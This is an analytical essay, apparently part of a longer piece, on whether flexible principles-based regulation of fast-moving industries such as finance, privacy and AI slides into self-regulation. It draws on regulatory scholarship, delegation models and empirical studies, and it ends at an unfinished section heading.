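# Does flexible, principles-based oversight of fast-moving technology collapse into self-regulation?

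## What is principles-based oversight?

Under principles-based oversight, the law states broad aims and lets each firm choose how to meet them. Financial regulators have used this approach most, and lawmakers in other fields keep returning to it. The legal scholar Julia Black (2008), in *Forms and Paradoxes of Principles Based Regulation*, illustrates it with two ways of protecting a stockbroker's customers. The law could set a detailed rule that brokers must execute every order for fewer than 10,000 securities within one business day, or a principle that they must pay due regard to their customers' interests and "treat them fairly".

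The one-day requirement is a rule, meaning a legal requirement precise enough that both sides know in advance what breaks it. The fairness requirement is a principle, meaning a legal requirement that states a broad aim and leaves someone to decide later what it means in a given case. A broker can escape the rule by bundling small orders into one large order, and some customers would do better if the broker filled their order gradually over several days than within one day. The principle is much harder to dodge, but a broker may not learn what counts as unfair until the regulator objects.

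Adding detail makes a rule more predictable only up to a point. Black argues that as definitions and exceptions multiply, the gaps and contradictions between them do too, until a long rulebook can be as uncertain as a single sentence about fairness. A requirement is predictable when the regulator and the firm interpret it the same way.

Nearly all real regimes mix principles and rules. Cristie Ford's *Principles-Based Securities Regulation in the Wake of the Global Financial Crisis* (2010) compared securities and derivatives statutes from Canada, Britain and the United States. It found that most of them write fraud provisions as principles, because a definition of fraud has to cover schemes nobody has thought of yet. Most also set out the procedure for hearings and investigations in rules, so that people facing a powerful agency know their rights. "Principles-based" is therefore a matter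 of degree. The Financial Services Authority (FSA), then Britain's financial regulator, called its approach "more principles-based" even though its handbook ran to several thousand pages.

The wording of a requirement does not determine who interprets it. For several years Montana had no numerical daytime speed limit and told motorists to drive at a speed that was "reasonable and prudent". That was a principle, but as Ford points out, it left the decision to the police officer at the roadside. In principles-based oversight, the firm decides first, and the regulator may or may not challenge that decision later. The rest of the argument depends on whether the regulator does so and whether its view then prevails.

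### Who does what

Regulation consists of several tasks, and a state can delegate some while keeping others. In *Responsive Regulation*, Ayres and Braithwaite (1992) divide regulation into legislative, executive and judicial functions, and stress that delegating the legislative function to a firm does not mean delegating the other two. A slightly finer division is more useful here, because different people may write a requirement and later revise it. The five tasks are setting the aim, writing the details, checking compliance, punishing breaches and revising the requirements.

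At one end of the scale, under detailed rules, the state does all five. At the other end is self-regulation, in which firms, alone or through a trade body, write, check and enforce their own rules and no public authority can overrule them. Many writers use the term more loosely. *Self-Regulation* (Ogus, 1997), an encyclopedia entry, applies it to everything from purely private arrangements to delegated rules that the state enforces. Under that broader definition, whether oversight collapses into self-regulation has no clear answer, because much ordinary regulation would already count as self-regulation.

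Two arrangements fall in the middle. The stricter is enforced self-regulation, which the criminologist John Braithwaite proposed in *Enforced Self-Regulation* (1982). The government requires every company to draft rules for its own circumstances. Citizens' groups can comment on the draft, and then an agency approves it or sends it back as too weak. The agency may not approve anything below a minimum, or floor, that the legislature has set. Once its rules are approved, the company sets up an internal inspection group, and government inspectors mostly audit that group's independence and toughness. If managers overrule the group, its director must tell the agency or face criminal liability. Breaking the approved rules is an offence.

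Braithwaite proposed these arrangements because companies may be more capable than the government of regulating their own business but are "not necessarily more willing to regulate effectively". He thought a voluntary programme would stop many violations that cost the company money and others that make no difference to its finances. It would even stop some that are profitable in the short term, because doing so keeps employees committed to compliance. But managers would commonly ignore recommendations whose costs extended beyond the short term.

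Management-based regulation asks less. The law requires a firm to plan for and manage a risk, but does not say what the plan must achieve. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, studied three American examples that differ a good deal in how much the state keeps for itself:

- Meat and poultry plants must identify the points in production where contamination could occur, set a limit for each and keep records. They need no approval in advance, but federal inspectors can read the plan and the records, take their own samples, and find a plant in violation if its plan is inadequate.
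- Firms that handle dangerous chemicals must analyse what could go wrong and write operating procedures. Environmental inspectors may arrive unannounced to see whether a firm has a proper plan and has followed it.
- Massachusetts requires heavy users of toxic chemicals to plan how to use less of them. A planner authorised by the state must certify each plan, but the firm need not carry it out, and the public cannot read it.

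| Arrangement | Sets the aim | Writes the details | Checks compliance | Punishes breaches | Revises the requirements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed rules | State | State | State | State | State |
| Enforced self-regulation | State, with a floor | Firm, subject to state approval | Firm's inspectors, audited by the state | State | Firm proposes, state approves |
| Management-based regulation | State | Firm; some schemes require approval | Firm keeps records; state usually inspects | State, though in some schemes only for failing to plan | Firm updates its plan; state can change the duty to plan |
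| Self-regulation | Firm or trade body | Firm or trade body | Firm or trade body | Firm or trade body | Firm or trade body |

Principles-based oversight has no row of its own in the table. The state sets the aim and the firm makes the first attempt at the details. After that, a regime can resemble either of the middle rows or drift toward the bottom one. The economic case for leaving details to firms is that they usually know their own risks and costs best, and it applies to both middle rows.

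### Black's four forms

Because the same words in a statute can sit on top of very different practice, Black distinguishes four forms of principles-based regulation.

In the formal version, principles appear in the rulebook but nothing else has to change. Her example is American accounting. When the energy company Enron failed, many people blamed rule-bound American standards and praised Britain's principles. The legal scholar David Kershaw compared the relevant provisions and found them almost identical, with the difference being how people applied them.

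The substantive version is the reverse, a change in regulatory practice without principles in the written rules. British Columbia passed a principles-based securities act in 2004 but never brought it into force. Its securities commission still changed how it monitored and enforced the existing law. In Black's account of this form, the regulator and the firm repeatedly discuss a requirement's purpose, and the regulator negotiates before it punishes. It also looks at outcomes and the firm's internal controls, and expects the firm to work out how the requirement applies.

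Full principles-based regulation has both the wording and the practice, and the FSA came closest to it. It had eleven Principles for Business, and it applied one of them, the duty to treat customers fairly, by examining how firms designed, marketed and sold a product and what they did after the sale. It could also punish firms for breaching the principles alone. Traders at Citigroup's London office built a program that placed sell orders for government bonds across many European markets at once. They sold €12.9 billion of bonds within seconds, then bought back €3.8 billion at lower prices. At least one market closed. No rule forbade any of this, but in 2005 the FSA fined the bank £4 million and took back £9.96 million of profit for lack of due care and poor risk controls.

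In the polycentric form, other parties help decide what the principles mean. A company on AIM, the London Stock Exchange's junior market, must keep a "nominated adviser", a firm that guides it on questions such as what counts as appropriate corporate governance. The FSA cut its money laundering rules to two pages and relied on guidance from an industry steering group. Such guidance works as a code of practice, which sets out one accepted way to meet a legal duty and is often drafted with industry. The FSA also offered to "confirm" such guidance, which gave firms that followed it some protection without making it compulsory.

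### What counts as collapse

Looking back at the 2008 crisis, Ford warned that enforced self-regulation can "slide into bare self-regulation" when the regulator stops participating meaningfully. In a complete collapse, the law stays in force, but the firm alone writes the details, judges its own compliance and can loosen the terms.

All three conditions have to hold, and each can be checked against evidence. Has a public authority ever sent a firm's details back, or could it? Has it reached a verdict on compliance that differed from the firm's own, and enforced it? Could the firm weaken its commitments next month without anyone's consent? The Citigroup fine is good evidence on the second point, for that regulator at that time, because the FSA's view of due care prevailed over the bank's. But it is one case, and the FSA had initially said it would not take enforcement action on principles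 alone.

When a regulator has the power to overrule firms but never does, the firms may be behaving well, or nobody may be reading their plans. Counting rejections cannot show which. A power should count for little if the regulator lacks the means to use it, so it is more useful to ask whether the regulator could disagree if it wanted to. Ford's conditions for effective oversight are a fair checklist: enough staff, reliable information about the industry, the expertise to question it, and some scepticism.

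Other failures can be mistaken for collapse into self-regulation. A law can be lenient. Massachusetts asks a firm for a plan and lets the firm ignore it, but the state chose that standard and the firm cannot lower it further. A law can also go unenforced, like a speed limit on a road without patrols. Drivers can break the limit but cannot change it, and their breaches are obvious once the police return. In regulatory capture, a regulator comes to serve the interests of the firms it oversees, but it may still write every detail of the rules itself, in the firms' favour.

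The distinctions matter because the remedies differ. A legislature can tighten a lenient law, and a government can hire inspectors to enforce a neglected one. After oversight collapses into self-regulation, new inspectors achieve little at first because they can only check the firm against a standard it wrote and can rewrite.

### The drift back to rules

Principles can also fail in the opposite direction, by hardening into rules. AIM's published rules set no minimum share of a company that had to be on offer to the public, but the exchange expected at least 10 per cent as a rule of thumb, and its regular advisers knew this. Officials find it easier to apply a fixed number than to judge each case. Firms also have reason to want rules, since the regulator may interpret a principle differently than they do. Black argues that if every misreading brings a penalty, firms will demand detailed requirements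 until the principles-based regime disappears. Without being forced to, the FSA explained fair treatment of customers in so many speeches and policy papers that compliance officers combed each one for hints. Black counts this among the paradoxes of the approach, because language meant to make duties clear can end up obscuring them.

Courts can strike down a broad standard for vagueness. Montana's Supreme Court held that the state's "reasonable and prudent" speed limit was too vague to satisfy the state constitution, and the state repealed the limit in 1999.

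A principle tends toward self-regulation when nobody outside the firm interprets it. If officials interpret it constantly, it tends to become a rulebook, but without the debate that usually precedes one. Keeping a principle flexible takes steady work by the regulator, which is easy to forget when principles are attractive because they look cheap to run.

### The pacing problem

Flexible law appeals most where technology changes faster than statutes can. In 2011 the legal scholar Gary Marchant argued that regulators face a "pacing problem", and Verfassungsblog's *The EU’s Pacing Problem* (2023) applies the idea to European AI law. Wallach and Marchant expect traditional regulation of fast-moving technologies to yield "no regulation or bad regulation", because lawmakers either act too late or rush out rules that soon become obsolete.

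Ayres and Braithwaite had already described how rules written by firms might help. Suppose researchers discover that an industrial chemical causes cancer. An agency drafting one rule for all firms can spend years answering objections from every industry that uses the chemical. Under enforced self-regulation, the state orders all firms to write stricter rules at once, the willing ones start following theirs, and the agency spends its time on the rest. The argument is plausible, though it assumes the agency can judge many different rulebooks quickly. Oversight could also collapse into self-regulation, because a firm that can change its rules quickly can weaken them quickly unless somebody else must agree.

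Marchant, in *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem*, goes further and prefers soft law for AI, meaning non-binding guidelines and standards, though only as the least bad choice. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) disputes the common belief that rapid technological change calls for equally rapid lawmaking, and Rinehart (2025), in *The Value of Waiting*, argues that in a young market it is often best to wait and see where problems arise. Waiting does little harm if existing law on fraud, negligence or product safety already covers the harm in question, but otherwise it amounts to self-regulation by default.

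Finance, the internet and AI are comparable because their products change quickly and firms know far more about them than overseers do. Financial supervisors used principles-based oversight on a large scale before the 2008 financial crisis, while American internet firms regulated themselves for years with little legal backing. The AI laws of 2024 to 2026 also leave much of the detail to developers, whose models improve every few months.

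## When does it pay to leave the details to firms?

Working out what a broad legal aim requires in a particular case costs money, whoever does it. In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) compared doing that work before anyone acts with doing it afterwards. Kaplow calls principles "standards".

Rules usually cost more to create, because the lawmaker has to study the problem and fix the answer in advance. Principles usually cost more to use, because each firm has to pay for advice on how they apply to it and each court has to work out the answer afresh. The choice depends heavily on how often the question comes up. Suppose a precise rule costs $5 million more to draft than a principle but saves $10,000 each time someone applies it. The rule pays for itself after 500 uses. A numeric speed limit is worth drafting because millions of drivers decide every day how fast to go, but a fraud that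 happens only once doesn't justify its own rule.

Kaplow also argues that firms are more likely to act on a rule than on a principle if they can find out cheaply what the rule requires. He separates when a law's content is decided from how detailed it is. When rules catch harmless conduct or miss harmful conduct, as people often complain, much of the problem is that the rules are crude, and a lawmaker who is willing to pay for the drafting can write a subtle one.

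Fast-moving technology makes rules less attractive on this account. *Law Proofing the Future* applies Kaplow's argument to technology law and concludes that the clarity of rules becomes a liability when they are slow and costly to change. In the invented example, a rule used 200 times a year takes two and a half years to break even, so it never does if the technology makes it obsolete after one. A rule for the most advanced AI developers would also get few uses, because it would apply to only a handful of companies.

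### A firm that knows more but wants less

Kaplow's comparison is about the cost of finding the right answer and leaves aside Braithwaite's worry that the party best able to find it may not want to act on it. Economists analyse this problem with a model of delegation that Bengt Holmström developed in work from 1977 and 1984.

Let x be the best level of some safeguard, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. Only the firm knows x. It wants to provide x − b, where b is its bias, or how far it wants to fall short. The regulator's loss is the square of the gap between x and the level the firm provides, so doubling the gap quadruples the loss. The regulator cannot pay the firm to do better and can only limit the levels it may choose. *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States* (Anesi and Seidmann, 2011) describes Holmström's original model, in which the better-informed party wants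 more than it should. Reversing the bias changes only the direction.

If the regulator sets a fixed rule, its best choice is the middle of the scale, 0.5. The average loss is then the variance of x, which is 1/12, or about 0.083, however biased the firm is. If the firm chooses freely, it provides x − b and the loss is always b². Free choice is therefore better when the firm's bias, b, is smaller than the regulator's uncertainty, measured by the standard deviation of x, which is about 0.29.

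A third policy does better than both. The regulator sets a floor, f, and lets the firm choose any level at or above it. The firm chooses the floor whenever it would prefer a lower level, which happens when x is below f + b. In those cases x averages (f + b)/2, which is also the best single level for them. Setting f equal to this average gives f = b, so the floor should equal the bias. The firm then chooses its preferred level when x is above 2b, and the average loss is b² − (4/3)b³.

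| Firm's bias, b | Fixed rule at 0.5 | Free choice | Free choice above a floor at b | How often the floor binds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.083 | 0.010 | 0.009 | 20% of cases |
| 0.2 | 0.083 | 0.040 | 0.029 | 40% |
| 0.3 | 0.083 | 0.090 | 0.054 | 60% |
| 0.4 | 0.083 | 0.160 | 0.075 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.250 | 0.083 | 100% |

The floor hardly matters for a firm whose interests nearly match the public's. At b = 0.4 it matters a great deal, because free choice is almost twice as bad as a fixed rule, while free choice above a floor is still slightly better than the rule. At b = 0.5 the floor reaches the middle of the scale and the firm never wants to exceed it, so it has no discretion left. *Benefiting from Bias* (Ball and Gao, 2023) summarises later work showing that a single limit on the firm's choice stays optimal under much looser assumptions than Holmström's.

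The case for leaving the details to firms does not hold under all assumptions. *Optimal delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2008) shows that letting the informed party choose anything within a range is best when its preferences are close enough to those of the party delegating the decision, and applies the result to the regulation of a monopolist that knows its own costs. This approach can fail if the firm's preferred safeguard barely changes with the real risk, because the firm then won't use its freedom to respond to risk, which was the reason for giving it any.

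Anesi and Seidmann found that a short menu of permitted safeguards can also work better than a range when only a few levels of risk are possible. The regulator spaces the options so that the next laxer one is a little too lax even for the firm. The firm then chooses the stricter one, so it always provides more than it would like.

The regulator could instead keep the decision and ask the firm for advice. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, compared the two and found that handing over the decision is better as long as the conflict of interest is not too large relative to the uncertainty. A biased firm slants its advice and the regulator, knowing this, discounts it, so some of the firm's information is lost. Dessein also found that keeping a veto usually makes the regulator worse off unless the conflict is extreme.

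That is a problem for enforced self-regulation, in which the agency approves or rejects each firm's draft rules. A firm that expects rejection has reason to write what will pass and withhold the rest. A floor avoids this problem because the regulator sets it before seeing any proposal. The exception for extreme conflict may also apply where lax safeguards are very profitable.

All of this depends on the regulator keeping its word. Suppose a firm with a known bias of 0.2 chooses a safeguard level of 0.5. The regulator can infer that the best level is 0.7 and demand that next time. A firm that expects this will stop revealing what it knows. In *Relational delegation*, Alonso and Matouschek (2007) studied regulators, managers and other principals with varying power to commit, and found that for small biases a simple limit is best. Handing over the decision with no limit can be best only if their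 power to commit is weak.

In Holmström's model the firm already knows the right answer. Often a firm must spend money or effort to find out, and Ball and Gao show that this changes what the regulator should allow. If the firm's bias is small, the regulator should forbid the level an ignorant firm would pick by default, as well as levels that are too lax. A firm that has not investigated must then choose a level it dislikes, which gives it a reason to investigate. Discretion therefore has a second benefit, since a firm with no choice to make has little reason to study its own risks. Banks that use internal models to calculate how much capital they need are a real example of informed firms with a bias, and their supervisors had to decide how far to trust the results.

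### Revising rules more often

The delegation model describes a single decision, while the argument for flexible law is mostly about change over time. A simple illustrative calculation, not a published result, connects the two.

Suppose the regulator can identify the best safeguard level when it writes a rule, but that level then drifts randomly with a variance of 0.04 a year. The typical gap between the rule and the best level is 0.2 after one year and 0.4 after four. The expected squared gap t years after a revision is 0.04t, so if the regulator revises the rule every T years, the average loss is 0.02T. If a firm with b = 0.2 chooses freely, the loss is 0.04. The rule therefore has a lower average loss only if the regulator revises it more often than every two years.

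The break-even time between rule revisions lengthens quickly as the firm's bias grows. At b = 0.1 the regulator would have to revise the rule more than twice a year to do better than free choice, but at b = 0.4 it could wait almost eight years. Faster change shortens the break-even time. If the variance is four times as large, the two-year limit for b = 0.2 falls to six months.

Faster rule-making thus substitutes for discretion. A government that can revise a technical requirement every six months has less need to trust firms than one that takes five years, even if the firms are equally biased. But each revision incurs the drafting cost Kaplow describes. If that cost is equivalent to 0.02 units of loss, the best timetable for b = 0.2 is one revision a year. The total loss, including the cost of revisions, is then 0.040, the same as under free choice. If each revision costs more than 0.02,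 no timetable beats free choice.

A legislature can give discretion to a public agency instead of the firm. In *Gridlock and Delegation in a Changing World*, Callander and Krehbiel (2014) modelled statutes whose effects drift as the world changes while a legislature struggles to amend them. They found that requiring large majorities for new laws and letting an agency adjust policy, each often criticised on its own, can together limit the damage from this drift. The argument that technology moves too fast for legislatures therefore supports delegating to somebody, but delegating to the firm needs a further argument about who knows more and whose bias is smaller.

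When risks are rising, an outdated minimum standard also does less harm than an outdated rule that requires an exact level of safeguards. If the best level rises far above the old minimum, the minimum no longer constrains firms, and the public is no worse off than if firms had chosen freely. The exact requirement, however, gets worse every year as the best level rises. If risks fall instead, an old minimum forces firms to spend money on unnecessary safeguards.

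### How the threat of enforcement changes an industry's behaviour

So far we have assumed that the firm obeys whatever limit the regulator sets. In practice someone has to check, and industries often offer to do it themselves. *Self-Regulation and Government Oversight* (DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty, 2005) models an industry body that polices fraud by its own members, as the New York Stock Exchange did.

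A broker invests a customer's money, and only the broker sees whether the investment does well. The broker can therefore falsely report a bad result and keep the difference. To deter this, the industry body can investigate reported bad results and fine the liars, or the customer can offer a success fee large enough to make honesty more profitable. Investigations are cheaper for customers, but the body works for the brokers, so it investigates rarely and customers have to pay the fees. Control of enforcement alone gives brokers who otherwise compete with one another something close to monopoly power.

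Suppose the government can also investigate, at a higher cost per case, after seeing what the body has done. It wants a certain total amount of investigation and will make up any shortfall. Customers pay for investigations, so the more expensive government ones would drive some customers away and hurt the brokers. The body therefore investigates just enough that the government adds nothing.

Van Koten and Ortmann (2014), in *Self-Regulatory Organizations under the Shadow of Governmental Oversight*, tested this in a laboratory game with points at stake. In their baseline version, the self-regulatory body and the government could each investigate none, 32 per cent or 67 per cent of cases, and a government investigation cost four times as much as the body's. Without a government, the body would earn 17 points by investigating 32 per cent of cases and 11 by investigating 67 per cent. When there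 is a government, it responds to the body's choice of 32 per cent by investigating another 32 per cent, which cuts the body's score to 10. Choosing 67 per cent keeps the government out and earns the body 11, one point more. The experimental results matched the model's predictions.

The threat of government oversight makes an industry police itself only as strictly as the government would. If officials lack the staff or skill to investigate, or find it very expensive, they would do little checking themselves, so the industry can keep them away with very little of its own. But a capable regulator that brings no cases may still be the reason an industry is strict.

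That conclusion holds only if the government can see how much checking the body really does. Van Koten (2018), in *Self-regulation and Meta-regulation*, altered the model so that the body could secretly do less checking than it announced. The government cannot respond to cuts it does not see, so the body stops checking altogether. The government expects this and does all the checking itself, at the higher cost. Laboratory tests supported this prediction too. To prevent this outcome, the government need only verify that the body does what it announced and punish it if it does not.

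### What the models leave out

In the delegation model, the regulator knows the firm's bias and sets the floor alone. Real firms lobby over the floor and often supply the evidence officials use to set it. A firm that persuades the regulator that its bias is 0.1 gets a floor of 0.1. If its true bias is 0.4, the average loss is 0.102, which is higher than under a crude fixed rule.

The models also mostly leave out what the regulator learns. An agency gains expertise by writing rules and inspecting plants, and one that delegates for ten years may no longer be able to judge whether it should take a decision back from firms. But discretion can also help a regulator learn, because it can watch many firms try different safeguards, a benefit that a single-firm model cannot include.

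Squared loss treats too much protection and too little as equally bad. That is wrong for irreversible harm, and correcting it can make a fixed rule better than free choice. If a shortfall counts four times as much as an equal excess, the best fixed rule rises from 0.5 to about 0.67 and has a loss of 0.148, compared with 0.160 for free choice at b = 0.2. A floor still beats both, with a loss of 0.096, but the best floor is now 0.4, twice as high as under equal weighting.

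Averages may be the wrong measure if one failure could be catastrophic. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a regulator that must commit to a rule for AI development without knowing how productive safety research is. The options include reserving a minimum share of computing power for safety work, pausing capabilities research, and making researchers work with an older model. The regulator wants guarantees that hold at every level of productivity it cannot rule out, so it plans around the lowest plausible level rather than the average. If that level is too low, no rule can keep the regulator's promises on both risk and timing.

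Assuming a single firm is another simplification. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a developer that builds a general-purpose AI system and a specialist company that adapts it for a particular use. In the model, a weak minimum safety standard that applies only to the specialist can backfire, because the developer moves first and can invest less in safety, knowing that the specialist will have to make up the difference.

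For fast-moving industries, the model's most serious omission is that it holds the firm's bias, b, constant. A firm's temptation to cut safeguards grows with the revenue at stake and with the fear that a rival will launch first, and both can change faster than the technical risk does. If the bias doubles from 0.2 to 0.4 while the floor stays at 0.2, the average loss rises from 0.029 to 0.088, slightly worse than under the fixed rule. The regulator would have to reassess the firm's incentives as often as it reassesses the technology, and firms have good reason to hide those incentives.

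## How does discretion pass to the regulated firms?

A firm can gain control of a vague requirement without breaking the law or lobbying to change it. Suppose a statute requires companies to take reasonable care of their customers' data. Its wording may stay the same for twenty years while the companies come to decide what reasonable care involves, whether they have taken it and when to relax the standard. This can happen even if officials are diligent and honest, because each step can look sensible at the time.

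Discretion begins to pass to firms because they hold the information regulators need. A company knows what data it holds, who can see them and what went wrong last month, and the regulator finds out mostly by asking. Regulators can reduce this dependence by sending in outsiders, but outsiders do not always stay independent. In the United States, a company that has broken securities law sometimes has to accept a monitor who reports on its compliance. *New Governance in the Teeth of Human Frailty* (Ford, 2009) found that some of these monitorships were weak in practice. Monitors need to be impartial, able to investigate and detached enough to doubt the company's account, and nobody made sure that they were.

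Regulators and firms then often settle the meaning of the vague words in private. Black calls these exchanges "regulatory conversations" and treats them as a normal part of applying principles. They save time and help the firm learn what the regulator wants, but customers and competitors rarely take part. Regular participants in AIM, London's junior market, had learned what the exchange expected through years of dealing with one another. In 2007 the exchange had to write some of this down because newcomers did not share that knowledge. Ford adds that giving reasons and solving problems together stop working as checks when everyone in the conversation wants the same thing, as in a market bubble.

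### How common practice becomes the legal standard

Once many firms do roughly the same thing, that practice starts to look like the definition of reasonable conduct. The sociologist Lauren Edelman calls this legal endogeneity, meaning that the organisations a law is supposed to govern end up shaping what the law means. She and two colleagues set out the idea in *The endogeneity of legal regulation* (1999), using the example of American employers' grievance procedures.

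The Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibited discrimination at work but left employers unsure how to show they were complying. Personnel managers and lawyers responded with internal complaint procedures modelled on courts, and spread the belief that these would protect a company from lawsuits. Judges then began to accept the procedures as evidence of fair treatment, which made the belief true, although Congress had never decided that the Act required a complaint procedure.

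In *When organizations rule* (2011), Edelman, Krieger and colleagues found that complaint procedures, staff evaluations and anti-harassment policies first became symbols of compliance inside companies, and that judges later came to see them the same way. In *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose* (2015), Krieger, Best and Edelman studied a representative sample of federal judges' opinions in job discrimination cases from the first 35 years after the Act. Using logistic regression to account for several circumstances at once, they found that employers were much more likely to win when judges relied on the existence of such procedures without examining whether they worked.

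This is good evidence that some judges accepted employers' own idea of compliance, but weaker evidence that doing so decided the cases. A judge who already found the employer's story convincing might mention the complaint procedure as one more reason, and employers with good procedures may discriminate less. The study also concerns courts, which see only disputes that reach them. A regulator can inspect a procedure before anyone complains, so it has a better chance of finding out whether the procedure has any effect.

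Regulators often check procedures because they cannot easily measure results, and paperwork can then stand in for the results. An inspector who cannot tell how safe customers' data are can still check that the company has a policy, a training course and a signed form. Bamberger and Mulligan (2013), in *Privacy in Europe*, quote a review of European data protection law that warned of "paper regulatory compliance" built from policies, notifications and contracts. That law had many specific formalities, so detailed rules can produce empty paperwork too, but under a vague law the firm also designs the forms.

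### Enforcement, amendments and competition

Regulators hesitate to punish conduct they never warned anyone about. In Britain, firms sold people unsuitable personal pensions for years before the FSA's predecessor, the Securities and Investments Board, ordered them to review past sales. The Board relied on broad duties to know the customer and recommend suitable products. Firms accused it of applying the law retrospectively, but Black notes that it had the will and enough political support to go ahead. A more timid regulator might have given up. The longer a regulator stays silent about a practice, the stronger the firms' complaint becomes and the harder it is to bring an enforcement case.

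A firm that writes its own commitments can often rewrite them. Suppose a regulator checks a company against the company's own security policy, which promises a test every month. The company is in breach if it skips tests, but not if it first amends the policy to require a test every six months, even though customers are just as exposed. AI developers have already amended their frontier AI frameworks, which describe how they will assess and limit severe risks from their most capable models. Under Braithwaite's enforced self-regulation, by contrast, an agency has to approve the rules a firm writes.

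In principle, the regulator can still object that testing twice a year is not reasonable care, but to do that it needs its own view of what is reasonable. Solove and Hartzog (2014) argue that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, developed such a view on privacy, and that its standards are now specific enough to resemble rules.

The company that interprets the duty most strictly is at a competitive disadvantage, because it pays for tests its rivals skip and cannot charge more unless customers notice the difference. If the regulator leaves the laxest company alone, others have a reason to copy it, and its lower standard becomes the usual practice that everyone uses to judge what is reasonable.

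Ford's *Macro- and Micro-Level Effects on Responsive Financial Regulation* (2011) reports that the legal scholar Saule Omarova expects financial firms to behave better than this. A catastrophic error by one firm could damage the reputation of all of them, which gives them a reason to police one another. Something similar may happen in privacy, where officers at different companies share methods freely. One told Bamberger and Mulligan that protecting personal information was worth more to the whole industry than to any single company. But a shared reputation restrains a firm only if it expects to be around when the damage comes, and even then it can hope that other firms will do the work of protecting that reputation.

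### Black's seven paradoxes

Black describes seven paradoxes, each a way in which principles-based regulation can undermine a benefit that people expect from it. Some move power toward the firm, and others move it back to the regulator or to outside advisers. She derived them mainly from the FSA's practice and earlier research, and did not measure how often they occur.

| Paradox | Expected benefit | What can happen instead | Task affected |
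|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretive | General words leave room for judgement | Officials settle on a fixed meaning, which outsiders may not know | Writing the details |
| Communicative | Plain language makes duties clear | Guidance piles up, and lawyers and regulators read the same words differently | Writing the details |
| Compliance | Firms choose their own methods | Firms play safe and copy one another | Writing the details |
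| Supervisory and enforcement | Regulators can act against unforeseen conduct | Too little enforcement destroys credibility, while too much makes firms demand detailed rules | Punishing breaches, then revising the requirements |
| Internal management | Compliance staff gain influence | Weak compliance departments cannot cope with the extra judgements | Checking compliance |
| Ethical | Firms ask what the right conduct is | Firms calculate how much risk of a breach to accept | Checking compliance |
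| Trust | Regulators and firms learn to trust each other | The approach cannot work unless they already do | Every task except setting the aim |

None of the seven paradoxes is mainly about setting the aim, so the law's stated purpose can stay the same while other people take over applying it. In the compliance paradox, those people may be consultants. When the FSA asked firms to show that they treated customers fairly, a fairly small group of consultancies sold them systems for doing so. Black reports anecdotes of an "arms race" in which financial institutions bought the newest and most expensive models. The resulting practice may have been strict, but neither Parliament nor the regulator chose it.

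The internal management paradox is a problem because principles require compliance staff to make difficult judgements. In a survey by the accounting firm PwC that Black cites, 30 per cent of financial institutions said it was a significant hurdle that their boards did not fully accept or understand the compliance role. More than 40 per cent said their systems for operational risk, which includes legal and compliance risk, were much less developed than those for quantifiable risks such as credit risk.

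Black's ethical paradox arises when those staff do make judgements. A firm cannot be sure the regulator will agree with its interpretation, so it has to decide how much risk of disagreement to take. Consultants advised firms to weigh that risk against the cost of complying. A firm that does this treats breaking the law as an option, and its compliance staff can say that the managers who run the business "own" the risk. The same thing happens under detailed rules. Black thinks principles may make it worse because the uncertainty is greater, but says it is unclear whether they do.

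### When vague duties made firms do more

Bamberger and Mulligan found that some vague duties strengthened firms' internal practices. They studied how companies managed personal information in the United States, Germany, France and Spain. The strongest practices were in the United States and Germany, where companies had more room to interpret their duties. In France and Spain, regulators emphasised specific formal requirements, and firms concentrated on meeting them.

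The researchers conducted more than sixty interviews between 2008 and 2012, mostly with the people in charge of privacy at large companies. They found these people by asking academics, lawyers, regulators, campaigners and journalists to name leaders in the field. Initial interviews lasted 90 to 135 minutes. The researchers also interviewed regulators and outside lawyers, and examined organisation charts and internal procedures. The project later grew to almost a hundred interviews in five countries, according to Mulligan and Bamberger's *The Modern Privacy Function*.

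At the leading American companies, the chief privacy officer belonged to senior management and had trained staff in the departments that designed products. One company had twenty people working only on privacy and 300 more who dealt with it within their business units. The officers said vague law increased their authority, because their bosses could not look up what it required. One had been told only to create "a wonderful privacy program and you tell us what that means". Leading German companies had similar arrangements. In Spain, a central legal staff mostly handled privacy, and French companies varied widely in how much attention they gave it.

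In the interviews, German data protection officers were confident that they complied with the law, while French and Spanish officers often said that full compliance was impossible. A French officer who had worked in all four countries thought the Germans took compliance to mean having a sound process, while the others took it to mean satisfying every formal requirement.

An earlier study shows that vagueness alone does not explain the American result. In 1994 H. Jeff Smith examined seven American companies working under incomplete and ambiguous privacy laws with no effective oversight. Top executives seldom asked about privacy, and a middle manager said that he and his colleagues would "just try something". By 2012 Congress had still not passed a general privacy law, but the FTC had treated privacy as a consumer protection matter since 1995, holding public workshops and taking up complaints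 from campaigners. Forty-five states required companies to tell people when a security breach exposed their data, and journalists covered the breaches. Privacy officers had formed a professional association with more than 12,000 members.

Bamberger and Mulligan attribute the improvement to ambiguity combined with active regulators, publicity and outside pressure. In Germany, much of the pressure came from inside companies. Works councils, which represent employees, took an interest in how employers used personal data, and the law protected the data protection officer's job and access to the board. Enforcement also mattered under detailed rules, as in France, where several officers said that recent inspections and the publicity around them had led their companies to consider stronger privacy departments.

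The study has serious limits, some of which its authors acknowledge. They chose recognised leaders and did not claim that the results applied to companies in general, so the interviews cannot show whether an ordinary American company did better than an ordinary French one. According to Mondaq's *Minding the Gap*, they interviewed privacy officers at only nine companies in earlier research. The officers also had a personal stake in the answer, since vague law had made their jobs more important.

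A deeper problem is that the researchers judged success by the seniority of privacy staff and how closely they worked with product designers, and did not compare leaks, misuse or harm to customers. Edelman's research is a reason not to assume that an impressive department produces results. *Privacy, Practice, and Performance*, a later article in the *California Law Review*, makes the related criticism that companies' routines have led people to see internal procedure as the normal content of privacy law. Bamberger and Mulligan do have a reason to think the departments they studied were more than symbolic, because staff who take part in design can change a product before it exists. But settling the question would require evidence about the products.

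The contrast between vague and detailed law is also not sharp. German privacy law is more detailed than American law, and several of the pressures that made companies careful came from quite precise requirements, including the American duty to report breaches and the German duty on larger firms to appoint an independent officer. The study therefore supports law that leaves open how a company protects people but specifies what it must disclose and who within the company must have the power to object.

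### When uncertainty makes firms careful

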